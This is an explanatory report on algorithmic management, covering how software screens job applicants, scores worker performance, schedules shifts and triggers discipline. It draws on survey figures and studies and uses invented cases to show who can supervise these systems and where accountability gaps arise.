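# Algorithmic management in governments and companies, and who supervises it

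## What algorithmic management is and how common it has become

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do some or all of a human manager's work. The software may or may not use artificial intelligence (AI). The term covers both a fixed rule that rejects every job applicant without a driving licence and a trained model that predicts which warehouse worker will fall behind. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025) define it in much the same way in *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, a study for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. An employee who asks a chatbot to draft an email falls outside the definition because nobody is using the software to manage her.

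The term comes from research on ride-hailing, where an app offers drivers trips and tracks their ratings without a dispatcher. Other employers have since adopted similar methods, most of all in finance, information and communications, and transport, according to *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), a report by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working life.

Employers use such software in three main areas. In hiring, it sorts applications, scores tests or interviews, and narrows the list that a recruiter sees. In performance review, it turns records of work (calls answered, parcels scanned, customer ratings) into scores, and sometimes into a proposed bonus or warning. In workflow, it assigns, schedules and paces work, for example by setting who gets the Saturday shift, which delivery comes next, and how many minutes it should take.

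Performance and workflow tools need data about workers, so they usually come with digital monitoring, such as swipe cards, location tracking or logs of computer use. In *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) treat monitoring as a separate practice, though one that tends to bring algorithmic management with it. Other researchers count the two together, which greatly affects the statistics.

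### Three degrees of delegation

Tools vary in how much of a decision they leave to a manager, from nearly all of it to none. For a supermarket's weekly rota, if the system only informs, it forecasts how many customers will come on Friday, and the store manager writes the rota. If the system recommends, it drafts the rota, and the manager confirms or changes it. If the system decides, it sends the rota straight to the staff's phones, and the manager sees it at the same time as the staff.

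The same steps exist in the other fields. Hiring software may display a test score, propose a shortlist, or reject everyone below a cut-off without a recruiter opening the file. A performance system may show a manager how many calls each agent took, propose a warning for the slowest, or cancel the next shift of anyone whose score drops too far. An employer can often move a tool from one step to another by changing a setting.

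Recommendation is the hardest degree to judge from outside. It depends on human review, meaning that a person examines a single output before or after it takes effect, and on that person's freedom to override the output by deciding differently. Records list a manager as the human decision-maker whether she checks each draft against what she knows of her staff or confirms the drafts without checking them.

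### Who sees what, and who can change it

At least six parties have some control over an algorithmic management system, and none of them sees all of it. Their usual roles are as follows, though these vary with contracts and national law.

| Party | What it can usually see | What it can usually change |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor: the company that builds or sells the system | How the software computes its outputs; faults that customers report | The software itself, often for many customers at once |
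| Deployer: the organisation that uses the system, here usually the employer | The settings, the outputs for its whole staff, whatever the vendor documents | Thresholds, the degree of delegation, whether to use the system at all |
| Line manager | The output for each member of the team, and the work behind it if he was there | A single decision, if the deployer allows overrides |
| Worker or applicant | Her own work and the result; often neither the score nor the rule | Nothing directly; she can complain or sue |
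| Works council (a body that a firm's employees elect to represent them) or union | What the employer discloses, and patterns in workers' complaints | The terms of use, where law or a collective agreement gives it a say |
| Regulator | What it has the legal power and the staff to demand | The conduct of employer or vendor, by order or fine, often after the harm |

Supervision here means having both the power and the practical ability to examine a system, correct its decisions and stop it. Some supervisors have only part of this. For example, a regulator may have the right to inspect a system but no staff who understand the software. If a firm forbids overrides, a line manager who knows that a score is wrong can examine the decision but not correct it.

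An invented case shows how a wrong dismissal can pass through all six parties. Ana works in a parcel warehouse where software checks how many parcels each person scans against a target. For three weeks a shift leader assigns her to the damaged-parcel bench, where each parcel takes several minutes. The software used to exempt the bench, but the vendor's latest update removed the code that marked it, and the vendor does not know that this warehouse relied on the code. The employer's head office has set the software to recommend dismissal after three weeks below target, and nobody there tests updates. Ana's line manager, back from leave, sees a red score and the recommendation, cannot open the records behind them, and confirms the dismissal. The works council approved the target two years ago and is not told about updates. Ana's letter gives "sustained low productivity" as the reason, so she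 does not know to complain about a software fault. The regulator has no reason to investigate because it has received no complaint.

An accountability gap arises when no party that could have prevented a harmful decision has to answer for it. Ana's dismissal may be an example. The vendor could have prevented the error, but its contract is with the warehouse, not with her. The line manager had no way of seeing the mistake, but he has to answer for his confirmation. CEC European Managers, an association of managers, itself holds that managers stay accountable for outcomes even where technical systems carry out the daily control.

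That leaves the employer, which a court could order to compensate her. If we expect employers to test every update before letting software recommend dismissals, this employer was negligent and there is no gap in responsibility, because it could have prevented the harm. That expectation looks less realistic if the vendor changes the software every month and discloses little. The employer would then pay for an error it could hardly have caught, and nobody would be in a position to catch the next one. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) propose a rule that would keep the employer responsible even for software from an outside vendor, and would also make the vendor answer for a flawed system. Such a rule would give Ana someone to sue, but it might not give anyone the means to find the missing code.

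### How common the tools are

Most of the evidence comes from surveys, and their headline figures run from one worker in ten to nine firms in ten.

The highest figures come from employers. For the OECD study, Milanez and colleagues surveyed 6,047 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about 15 ways their firms might use software to manage workers. Four were ways of instructing workers (such as allocating schedules), seven of monitoring them (such as tracking work speed, location or the tone of calls), and four of evaluating them (setting targets, rewarding, sanctioning and keeping a leaderboard). A firm counted as an adopter if it provided software for at least one of these uses. The rates below come from *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, an OECD policy brief on the survey.

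| Share of managers whose firms provide | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one tool | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Instruction tools | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitoring tools | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluation tools | about 90% | 35% | 11% |

American firms also use more of the tools at once, with over three-quarters of US managers reporting ten or more of the 15. Outside the United States, firms are less likely to use the tools where the consequences for a worker are greater. Evaluation tools are much rarer than instruction tools in Europe and Japan, and in every country fewer firms use software to sanction poor work than to reward good work (14% compared with 23% across all six countries).

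Sixty percent of managers said the tools had improved their own decisions, but nearly two-thirds of those whose firms use the tools had noticed at least one problem. The most common, at 28%, was unclear accountability when a decision turns out wrong, a concern that unions and lawyers share. The inability to follow the software's logic and poor protection of workers' health followed at 27% each.

Nearly 90% of managers said their firm had some safeguard, such as written guidelines, an audit or a complaint channel, but the OECD calls for research into how well these work. About 63% of firms say they consult workers. TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee at the OECD, says in its response, *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, that these consultations mainly reach managers.

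Workers report much lower rates. The largest survey of them is AIM-WORK, run by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. Its contractor interviewed 70,316 working-age people by telephone in all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025. The Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) reports that software automatically allocates working time for 24% of EU workers and tasks for 21%. In Poland, it allocates tasks for 40% of workers. Fewer workers are evaluated automatically, which means that software ranks them, rewards them or cancels their shifts over a low score.

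Eurofound's figures come from a separate survey, with more than 36,600 interviews in 35 European countries in 2024. Among EU employees, 19% said that a computer program monitors their performance, the function that Eurofound links most consistently to poorer health. The figure for tasks was 18%, close to AIM-WORK's result, but for working hours Eurofound found 10% and AIM-WORK 24%. Wording may explain part of this difference. Eurofound counts employees who say that a program determines their hours to a large extent or to some extent (*Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)*, 2026), and an employee whose manager adjusts a computer-drafted rota might well answer no. A range is therefore a better estimate of automated scheduling in Europe than a single figure.

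The newest source on smaller firms is a Flash Eurobarometer, a quick opinion poll that the European Commission published on 14 October 2026. It found that 42% of the small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies surveyed already use "AI and algorithmic management", and another 21% plan to. The 42% is a poor measure of algorithmic management because the combined label would include a shop that has a customer chatbot but no software for managing staff. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* reports that customer service was the most common use, at 47% of users, ahead of monitoring performance and productivity (36%) and logistics, planning and staff scheduling (30%). Those last two uses come to roughly 15% and 13% of all the firms surveyed. Most users called their use limited and experimental, and 49% of companies said they do not trust automated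 systems with decisions about staff.

In the same poll, some 90% of companies said that people take the decisions and 2% that their systems are fully automated, according to Calea Europeană's *Eurobarometru*. The Brussels Times gives the 2% as a share of decisions instead, but on either reading full automation is rare by the companies' own account. The 90% is harder to interpret because the poll's definition, reproduced in dpa-AFX's *EU Survey Highlights Growing Use Of AI In European Companies* (2026), includes tools that make recommendations while a person takes the final decision. A company whose managers confirm every recommendation without reading it could therefore truthfully say that people decide.

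### Why managers and workers give different rates

Surveys of managers give higher figures than surveys of workers mainly because a manager reports whether the firm has a tool, while a worker reports whether the tool applies to her. If eight out of ten firms of equal size each schedule a quarter of their staff by software, a survey of managers gives 80% and a survey of workers gives 20%, and both are right. Real data show the same pattern. In a pilot for AIM-WORK in 2022 and 2023, about one worker in five in Germany and one in three in Spain was subject to at least one automated management system. In the OECD survey, 78% of managers in each of the two countries said their firm had a tool.

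The researchers' choice of what to count matters almost as much. The OECD includes software that collects data on workers, even if nothing processes the data afterwards. The Joint Research Centre classifies this as digital monitoring, which is far more common than algorithmic management. For example, employers digitally record the working hours of 37% of EU workers. By the Centre's classification, 39% of workers either use no digital tools or are subject to neither monitoring nor algorithmic management. About six in ten are therefore subject to at least one of them, which is much closer to the OECD's 79% for Europe.

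Workers' and managers' answers also differ because workers can report only the software they know about. The trade unionist Tea Jarc told Euronews (2025) that many workplaces bring in new algorithms "without informing trade unions" or the workers. She has a side in the dispute, but Ana's case shows how easily this could happen. Managers may overstate use, since the OECD asked what firms provide, and a firm can pay for functions that no one switches on.

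The employer surveys are the better guide to how many organisations have a system that someone ought to supervise, and the worker surveys to how many people are affected by its decisions. Neither helps much with measuring the use of these systems in hiring. The OECD's list contains no hiring tool, and the worker surveys are about people's jobs, so they miss applicants whom software rejected.

### Four views on who should supervise

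Some think the employer should supervise the system, because it chose the system, sees the results across its whole staff and can switch it off. Others prefer public authorities and courts, which can compel disclosure and do not profit from the system's speed. Others, including Aloisi and De Stefano, want workers and their representatives to bargain over a system's introduction and design, arguing that hearing about it shortly before installation gives them no real influence. Some would reserve certain decisions for people however good the software becomes. The European Parliament adopted a report in December 2025 calling for humans to have the decisive say on ending contracts and changing pay, according to Poland Insight's *MEPs Call for EU Rules on Algorithmic Management* (2026).

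## How hiring systems choose among applicants

Samir, an invented applicant, has been a hotel receptionist for six years and is applying for a customer-service job at an insurance company. The insurer keeps its applications in an applicant tracking system, a database that moves each one through the stages of hiring. Screening tools, often from other vendors, connect to this database.

### From the advertisement to the shortlist

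The first selection happens before Samir applies. The insurer pays a job board or social network to show its advertisement to people who are likely to respond, and the platform estimates who they are from what its users have clicked on and applied for. Zhao and Wei (2026) point out in their review of recruitment systems, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, that such data don't distinguish between whether people saw a job, wanted it and were qualified for it. If the platform rarely showed office jobs to hotel workers, few of them will have clicked on one, which looks the same in the data as a lack of interest. Samir might then never learn of the job, and the insurer would have no record of him.

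When an applicant sends a CV, parsing software extracts the employers, dates, job titles and skills and puts them into fields that other software can compare. An unusual layout can leave a field empty, and a poorly designed system would score the empty field as a missing qualification. Greenhouse, a vendor of hiring software, says its matching tool marks a CV it cannot analyse as needing manual review.

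Samir then answers knock-out questions about whether he is allowed to work in the country, whether he can work on Saturdays, and whether he has two years' experience in customer service. One wrong answer ends his application. These questions are cheap and treat everyone alike, but they leave no room for explanation. If Samir answers "no" to the last one because he has never worked in a call centre, nobody will ask whether his hotel work counts.

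Some early filters have little to do with the job. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied a recruitment firm in the Philippines that gave online applicants an "engagement score" based on how much detail they gave when they first expressed interest, and screened out those below a threshold. Filtering can also happen before an application reaches the employer's own system, as with a screening product from the job board Indeed.

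The software then scores the remaining applicants. Workday's *Concept: HiredScore Grades* (2023), a help page for one widely sold tool, describes a scale from A, for candidates who meet or exceed the basic requirements, to D, for those who do not meet them. Greenhouse sorts candidates into categories such as "Strong", "Partial" and "Limited". The recruiter usually starts with the best scores and may invite the top group to an automated test or interview, which produces a second ranking. She then picks a shortlist for the hiring manager, who knows the job best but meets only the shortlisted applicants. She can reject the others one at a time or, according to Workday's *Reference: HiredScore AI for Recruiting* (2024), in bulk.

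An applicant's score can come from fixed rules, a model trained on past cases, or a large language model given the job description in its instructions. Zhao and Wei find that working systems keep their keyword searches and hard filters when vendors add language models, so a single employer may use these older methods and a language model on the same applicant.

### Scoring by fixed rules

A fixed rule compares an applicant's CV with a list that a person wrote. It needs no other data and makes no predictions. greytHR's *How are candidates scored using the AI-based profile scoring?* lists four typical criteria: skills, experience, qualifications and location. Suppose the insurer weights them at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Samir has three of the four skills on the list (75 points out of 100), enough experience (100), half the desired qualifications (50) and a home nearby (100). His total is 30 +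 30 + 10 + 10 = 80. Anyone who knows the weights can check this total and tell him that he lost ten points for the missing skill and ten for the missing qualification.

The faults of such a system come from its list of requirements. A requirement may be irrelevant to the job, or it may be a proxy, a feature that carries information about a protected trait such as sex, race or age without naming it. Giving points for living nearby can favour one ethnic group where neighbourhoods are segregated. Employment gaps are more common among mothers, and a graduation year reveals an applicant's approximate age. Proxies also cause problems in the other kinds of scoring, where they are harder to spot because nobody wrote them down.

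Keyword rules also stop distinguishing between candidates once everyone knows which words to include. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on micro1, a recruitment platform that gives each CV a keyword-based score. One was a real search for a junior web developer that attracted 34,493 applicants. The researchers split the applicants into two groups with 35 shortlist places each, and in both groups more than 35 people had a perfect score.

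### Scoring by a trained model

To train a model, the developer collects past applications and labels each one. The developer then adjusts the model until its output for each application comes close to the label, so the choice of label determines what the model predicts.

If a model is trained to predict whether the employer hired each applicant, it learns to predict what past recruiters would have done. Suppose they hired 10 of every 100 qualified men and 5 of every 100 equally qualified women. A model that reproduces their decisions perfectly will rate these women half as likely to be hired as the men, and testing it against the old decisions will show no error because those decisions contain the same bias.

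Labels based on job performance, such as sales, length of stay or a manager's rating, are closer to what an employer wants to know. But they exist only for people the employer hired, so nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. If managers underrated some groups of staff, a model trained on their ratings will underrate similar applicants.

Deleting sex or ethnicity from the data does not solve the problem of bias, because the model can use other details that correlate with them. *Beyond the Name* (2026), a study of CVs without names and other identifying fields, found that language models could still infer a good deal about applicants' ethnic and cultural background from the remaining text. The study detected no effect on who was shortlisted, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because most of the models advanced every candidate and so left almost no differences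 to measure.

### Amazon's abandoned model and what vendors changed

The best-known failure of a trained model happened at Amazon. Dastin (2018) reported it for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, citing five people familiar with the project. In 2014, a team at Amazon began building software to rate applicants from one to five stars. The team created 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained them on CVs the company had received over ten years, most of them from men.

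By 2015, Amazon had realised that its models' ratings of applicants for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed". Amazon edited the models to ignore the particular terms it had found, but could not rule out other proxies for gender. The models also often recommended unqualified people. Amazon disbanded the team behind them by early 2017, keeping a much reduced version of the system for simple tasks such as removing duplicate profiles.

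It is unclear how much harm the tool did. Amazon said that its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman argues that a model trained to find CVs like those of existing staff is virtually certain to reproduce the make-up of the workforce. This is true if nobody corrects the model, but a developer can train a model to keep the differences between groups small. Amazon could find the fault because its own engineers had built the models and could see which words lowered a rating. An employer that buys a tool usually lacks this access.

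Vendors have since changed what they measure and what they train on, partly because of Amazon's experience. In 2018, Dastin reported that HireVue, which sells automated video interviews, analysed candidates' speech and facial expressions. The privacy group EPIC said in a later complaint, listed in its *Consumer Cases*, that facial expressions accounted for 10% to 30% of a candidate's score. According to HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement*, its software now scores only candidates' words and ignores their faces, body language, surroundings and tone of voice.

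HireVue's current interview models are trained on professional raters' scores of interview answers instead of on employers' past hires. According to HireVue's 2022 summary, the training set held more than 125,000 ratings of over 30,000 answers, or about four per answer. A model could match the raters closely and still be poor at identifying good employees if the raters were poor at it. The models are also weak on answers unlike those in the training set. HireVue warns that the software may be unable to score a very technical answer, which a recruiter in the field might recognise as excellent.

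Greenhouse avoids learning from past hires by having the recruiter choose and weight the criteria. Its system blocks users from adding a protected trait such as gender, and warns them if a skill could be a proxy for one. The company also pays an outside firm to test the tool for differences between groups. By contrast, Dayforce's *How Candidate Grades Are Determined* (2025) says that the grading software draws on each customer's own hiring practices, which could repeat Amazon's problem unless Dayforce corrects for it. Dayforce hides these grades for candidates who live in New York City, citing the city's legal requirements.

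### Scoring by a large language model

A large language model (LLM) generates text by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on patterns learned from enormous quantities of text. A vendor or recruiter can use one to screen CVs by writing a prompt that contains the job description, the CV and an instruction, such as to rate the candidate's fit from 0 to 100. The employer needs no records of past hires, so the method appeals to firms that hire only a few people a year. Greenhouse's matching tool runs on OpenAI's technology and takes the CV, the job post and the recruiter's criteria as input.

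Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that many smaller companies and government agencies use general-purpose models without adapting them, though business secrecy means there are no reliable figures. It is hard to say what an unadapted model's score predicts, because nobody has shown the model which of the insurer's employees did well in the job. If it gives Samir a 78, the score is only an estimate of how well his CV fits the job description.

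The scores can also be unstable. LLMs usually pick each word with some randomness, and Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (2026) reports that two recruitment platforms gave identical CVs different scores. If the cut-off is 70 and Samir's CV would get 68 on one run and 73 on another, whether he goes through depends on luck. Asking the model to compare two candidates instead of scoring each one does not remove the problem. *Beyond the Name* found that the result depends heavily on the order of the two CVs and on whether the model is allowed to declare a tie, and Castleman and colleagues found that models often pick a winner between equally qualified candidates.

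A model's bias may come from the text it was trained on, or from the developer's later attempts to correct that bias. Its direction can vary between models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that an older model favoured white applicants, while several newer ones slightly favoured black applicants. An employer therefore cannot rely on last year's test of its tool if the vendor has since switched to another model.

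### How an automated interview runs

The simplest kind of automated interview is recorded without an interviewer. In HireVue's version, applicants see a set of questions, record their answers when they choose, and can redo an answer that went badly. Software transcribes the recording, a language model turns the text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a second model converts those numbers into a score for a competency such as teamwork or problem solving. HireVue has 19 versions of the language model, each adjusted to a single competency. A transcription error, perhaps caused by an accent, can affect the score because the later steps use only the text.

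Recruiters using HireVue see candidates in tiers and in rank order, according to the company's one-page summary (HireVue, 2025). The employer chooses the tiers, the thresholds and what counts as a pass, according to HireVue's *AI Readiness Guide*. HireVue says its platform makes no hiring decisions, so it tells candidates who want to challenge a decision to go to the employer.

A voice interview is closer to a conversation. In the interviews that Jabarian and Henkel studied, the software called the applicant, disclosed that it was an AI, and explained that a human recruiter would evaluate the interview and decide. Speech recognition turned each reply into text, an LLM composed the next question, and a speech generator read it aloud. The questions followed the same guide that human recruiters used, which covered up to 14 topics, starting with where the applicant lived and which shifts were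 possible, then career goals, experience and education, and finally details of the job. A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes. Five percent of applicants ended the call because they did not want to talk to an AI, and the software had technical difficulties in 7% of cases.

Recruiters, not the AI, scored these interviews. Once an applicant had also taken a half-hour test of language and reasoning, a recruiter reviewed the recording, the transcript and the test results. The recruiter rated the interview on a three-point scale, considering the applicant's customer service experience, command of English, likelihood of leaving early and salary expectations, and then decided whether to make an offer. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) suggest that the main benefit was consistency, because human interviewers conduct quite different interviews even when they work from the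 same guide.

Micro1, the platform in Aka and colleagues' experiments, automated the scoring as well. Its AI interview takes 30 to 40 minutes and includes follow-up questions and, for technical jobs, a short coding task. An LLM then rates each skill as "Not Familiar", "Junior", "Mid-level" or "Senior", and the recruiter receives these ratings, an overall score, and a link to the video and transcript. Recruiters mostly do not open the link, so they rely mainly on a summary of the applicant's answers. On both platforms a person makes the decision, but the recruiters in the Philippines worked from the answers themselves.

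### Applicants use AI too

When software compares CVs with the job description, applicants have a reason to ask a chatbot to rewrite theirs in the description's wording. This may well work, since Privacy International found that generic CVs written by ChatGPT scored higher than human-written ones, even though the ChatGPT versions left out the names of employers and universities. Rewriting can also help applicants whose experience is real but badly described, such as a receptionist who never thought of his work as customer service.

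For employers, however, CVs become a weaker signal of skill as more applicants write them with AI. Aka and colleagues compared the skills candidates claimed with those they showed in the AI interview. About 21% of those who finished the interview had listed at least one required skill in which the AI rated them "Not Familiar". An independent developer who reviewed 60 of the interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's judgements about whether a candidate had shown any ability in a skill, so most of these gaps were probably real. But applicants exaggerated before chatbots existed, and the study does not establish how many of these CVs were written with AI.

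Employers have responded with more checks. Micro1 gives each interview a proctoring score, and a candidate needs at least 70% to pass. On its *Talent matching* page, Greenhouse advertises fraud detection that uses signals such as phone numbers, email and location. Each new check requires more of applicants or collects more data about them, and many may drop out. In the web developer search, only a quarter of the people micro1 invited to the interview completed it.

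### What a recommendation decides

Vendors say their tools do not reject anyone. Greenhouse says its matching tool never advances or rejects a candidate, and HireVue calls its scores inputs to an employer's decision. Whether recruiters actually control these decisions depends on how many applications they open.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply to the insurer and the tool ranks them all. The recruiter opens the top 50 applications, interviews 10 people and hires 1. Of the 999 people she rejects, 9 were interviewed and another 40 had their applications opened. Nobody looked at the other 950 applications, which are 95% of those rejected. The ranking decided the outcome for the applicant in 51st place, even though the tool only recommended an order and the recruiter may have pressed the button that rejected the 950 in bulk. That applicant may have scored a fraction of a point less than the one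 in 50th place.

The recruiter's review also catches only one kind of error. By reading the top 50 applications, she can spot candidates whom the tool ranked too high, but to find those it ranked too low, she would have to read some of the other 950. If she read 30 of those at random and found three candidates who deserved an interview, she could estimate that the tool had ranked about 95 such people too low, though a sample this small gives only a rough figure.

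A recruiter without a ranking tool would not read 1,000 applications carefully either. She might read the first 50 to arrive, or skim for familiar employers. Aka and colleagues consider such shortcuts unavoidable when there are so many applicants. The control group in their web developer search had 8,957 for 35 places. The tool's ranking may be a better shortcut than the alternatives, but one vendor's error can now affect the same kind of applicant at every employer that uses the tool. The US lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether the vendor should be held responsible for such errors alongside the employer.

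A recommendation can become a filter, as it did in the AI interview group of the same search. Of 25,536 applicants, 6,403 completed the interview and 287 met the platform's standard for a pass, which included two years of relevant experience for a junior job. The recruiters received all the applications and could shortlist anyone, but they did not consider the 19,133 people who had not finished the interview.

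According to Legal 500's *The Evolving Role Of AI In The Workplace* (2026), the UK's data protection regulator recently found that some employers were using automated decision-making in recruitment even though they thought they probably weren't.

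## How systems score performance, assign work and trigger discipline

Suppose that Samir, the hotel receptionist, gets the customer-service job at the insurance company. He was subject to the hiring software for a few weeks, but the software now used to manage him measures his work on every shift. He can lose a bonus or eventually the job because of its errors.

### From a measurement to a consequence

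These systems first collect data on workers. A phone system, for example, logs when each of a worker's calls starts and ends, while other workplaces use barcode scans, keystrokes, location or recorded speech. Software turns the data into a metric, such as an average of eight minutes per call, and compares it with a fixed target or with colleagues' results. The mildest action that follows is an on-screen prompt to keep calls short, and harsher ones are a smaller bonus, a written warning or dismissal.

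An error at one step carries over to the next. If the phone system counts a call as open while Samir waits for a frozen computer to restart, his average call time goes up. The manager who later reads "eight minutes, target six" cannot tell that the computer froze. A metric can also be accurate but unsuitable, as when Samir's calls are long because he gets the complaints other agents could not resolve.

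Payroll software can change a worker's pay without anyone announcing a decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026) describes how the software combines records of clock-ins, breaks and productivity with pay rules, which may change the recorded hours, make an automatic deduction or remove a worker's eligibility for a bonus. The payslip shows only the result, so the memo urges regulators to examine the whole "decision trail": the data, the rule, each change and the person who approved it.

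### Targets, rankings and chance

Everyone can in principle meet a fixed target, but if the employer ranks workers against each other, somebody always comes last, even in an excellent team.

Suppose an employer flags the 5% of staff with the lowest scores each week, and all its workers are equally good, so their scores differ only by chance. Each worker then has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of being flagged at least once in 12 weeks, although nothing is wrong with her work.

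In a workforce of 200, the system would flag ten people a week and about 92 different people over the 12 weeks. By chance, about 24 people would get at least two flags and about four would get at least three, so repeated flags are weaker evidence than they seem. If the employer dismissed everyone with three or more flags, those four would lose their jobs by chance.

Real workers differ, so a list of flagged workers includes both weak performers and unlucky ones. An employer can get some idea of the mix by checking whether workers who score low one month also score low the next. If most don't, the scores are largely noise. The check is less useful when bad luck persists, as it would for someone who always works in the slowest aisle.

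### Scheduling and dispatch

Scheduling software searches for the rota that minimises some quantity, usually labour cost, while meeting a set of constraints. Typically, each hour must have enough staff for the forecast demand, nobody can be scheduled when they are unavailable, and everyone must get the legal rest between shifts.

Suppose a café is open from 9:00 to 17:00, needs three people between 12:00 and 14:00 and one person the rest of the time, and pays €15 an hour. The cheapest rota takes 12 hours of work and costs €180. Shifts from 9:00 to 14:00, 12:00 to 17:00 and 12:00 to 14:00 would achieve this, but whoever gets the two-hour shift travels to work to earn €30. If the owner adds a rule that no shift may be shorter than four hours, the cheapest rota takes 14 hours and costs €210.

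The owner could instead allow short shifts but discourage them by having the software add a penalty to the calculated cost for each one. With a penalty of €20, the rota with the two-hour shift counts as €200, which is still less than €210, so the software keeps the short shift. With a penalty of €40, that rota counts as €220, and the software chooses the longer shifts.

Staff interests such as longer shifts, regular hours, early notice of changes and a fair share of free Saturdays affect an automated rota only if someone writes them into the system as rules and gives them enough weight. A law or collective agreement may require such rules, but someone still has to enter them. A manager who writes the rota by hand might avoid a two-hour shift because she would be embarrassed to ask anyone to work it, but she might also give the worst shifts to people she dislikes.

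Dispatch software matches drivers with passengers, or couriers with orders, many times an hour. Suppose driver A is two minutes from the first passenger and four from the second, while driver B is five minutes from the first and twelve from the second. Sending A to the first passenger and B to the second gives a total wait of 14 minutes, while swapping them gives 9. A platform that minimises total waiting will swap them, which doubles A's unpaid drive. How much work A has had in the past hour affects the choice only if the platform includes it in the calculation.

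On such platforms, the same app often assigns work, sets pay and applies penalties. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (Kumar and Narayanan, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 Indian gig workers and 21 other people with a stake in ride-hailing, delivery and home services. Workers did not understand how the apps allocated tasks, and some thought the apps favoured newcomers or people who worked longer hours. They also complained of penalties for delays outside their control, such as traffic, and the study reports that penalties can wipe out a week's income. Platforms can also cut workers off entirely by deactivating their accounts, and chat support handles such cases poorly. The sample is too small to show how common these problems are, but Uber and Ola drivers have taken similar complaints to court in the Netherlands.

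### Warehouses

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes warehouse work under such a system in detail. Cheon and Erickson interviewed 16 workers from 16 Amazon warehouses in 12 US states, and observed three of the workers' online communities between 2020 and 2022. They recruited the interviewees from these communities, where people often ask for help with their rates, so the sample may lean towards workers who struggle with the system. They interviewed no managers. The thresholds below come from the workers' accounts, and Amazon may have changed them since.

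A worker starts by scanning the barcode on her badge. Items, shelves and containers have barcodes too, so her scans produce a record of what she handled, where and when. The system uses this record to calculate her rate, the number of items she handles per hour. Workers said the standard for pickers, who fetch items from shelves, was over 200 an hour for new staff and 420 in peak season. One worker said that even 99.6% of the target counted as underperformance if the manager saw no excuse for it. He also said that the rate includes break time. A picker with a target of 200 an hour and a 15-minute break in a four-hour period would then have to pick 213 an hour while working.

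The system also tracks "time off task", meaning gaps between scans. A gap may be caused by a long chat with a colleague or by a scanner that has logged the worker out. After about three to five minutes without a scan, a worker may have to explain the gap to a manager, who can accept the explanation or give a warning. One worker said that more than two hours of recorded time off task meant instant dismissal.

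Some tasks, such as training a new colleague or restocking a packing station, produce no scans, so a worker doing them appears idle unless somebody enters a code. In the invented case of Ana, a missing code led to her dismissal.

Managers can edit the records to correct such errors. Workers said it helped to be on good terms with the manager. One worker's record wrongly showed an hour-long break. The worker had no trouble because the managers believed the explanation, but thought others might be less lucky.

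Managers also have their own figures to protect. One worker said that managers hide hours in the system to improve their throughput, the team's total volume divided by its total hours. If a team handles 9,000 items in 100 hours, its throughput is 90 an hour. If the manager moves ten of those hours to another category, throughput rises to 100 without anyone working faster. A court or works council that examines the records may assume they come only from scanners, when they partly reflect managers' choices.

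### Call centres

Call-centre supervisors used to judge agents by listening to a sample of their calls. Software can now score every call. It typically transcribes the conversation, then uses a model to classify what the speakers say as positive or negative (sentiment analysis). Some products also analyse tone of voice.

*AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of more than 700 workers in several UK call centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents were subject to constant voice recording. This typically includes sentiment analysis, but the figure is for recording, so the share of agents scored for sentiment may be lower. Union representatives from eight call centres told the researchers that sentiment-related metrics could change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40%.

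Scoring every call reduces the unfairness of judging a call-centre agent on a small sample. If a supervisor listens to five of an agent's calls in a month, one furious customer accounts for a fifth of the assessment. If software scores all 600, that customer hardly matters. But scoring more calls does not correct an error that affects all of them. If the software takes five points off every call because it handles the agent's accent badly, the agent's average will be five points too low however many calls are scored.

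It is unclear whether the British systems make such errors. Some workers reported unexplained drops in their scores after the software was introduced. Developers and managers usually assured them that it analyses only the technical content of a call, but many of the union representatives suspected that it reacts to accents and could disadvantage neurodivergent staff. An employer could check whether accents affect scores by having people with different accents read the same script and comparing the results. Workers cannot easily run this test because they lack access to the software and don't know the scoring criteria.

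In some of the call centres, agents could ask a manager to review a call with a bad score, but in others a review was hard to get. Pannini and Benassi found less hostility to the tools where challenges were easier. Many managers seemed to understand little about how the software produced its scores. These managers can still listen to a call and correct its score, but they are unlikely to notice that the software makes the same mistake with other agents.

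### Performance reviews drafted by AI

Most office work can't be measured as simply as items per hour, so employers rely more on written reviews. JPMorgan Chase lets managers draft these with an internal chatbot but forbids them to use AI to set performance scores or decide on pay and promotion, according to Carrier Management (2025). Citi and IBM have in-house tools for writing appraisals, Raconteur reports. Accenture planned a tool to summarise each employee's feedback and results for meetings where managers align their ratings, according to SHRM, an association for human-resources staff. Managers also use AI without a company tool. In a survey reported by TechRadar, 41% of managers admitted to drafting or revising a review with AI, and 26% of employees suspected AI had generated theirs.

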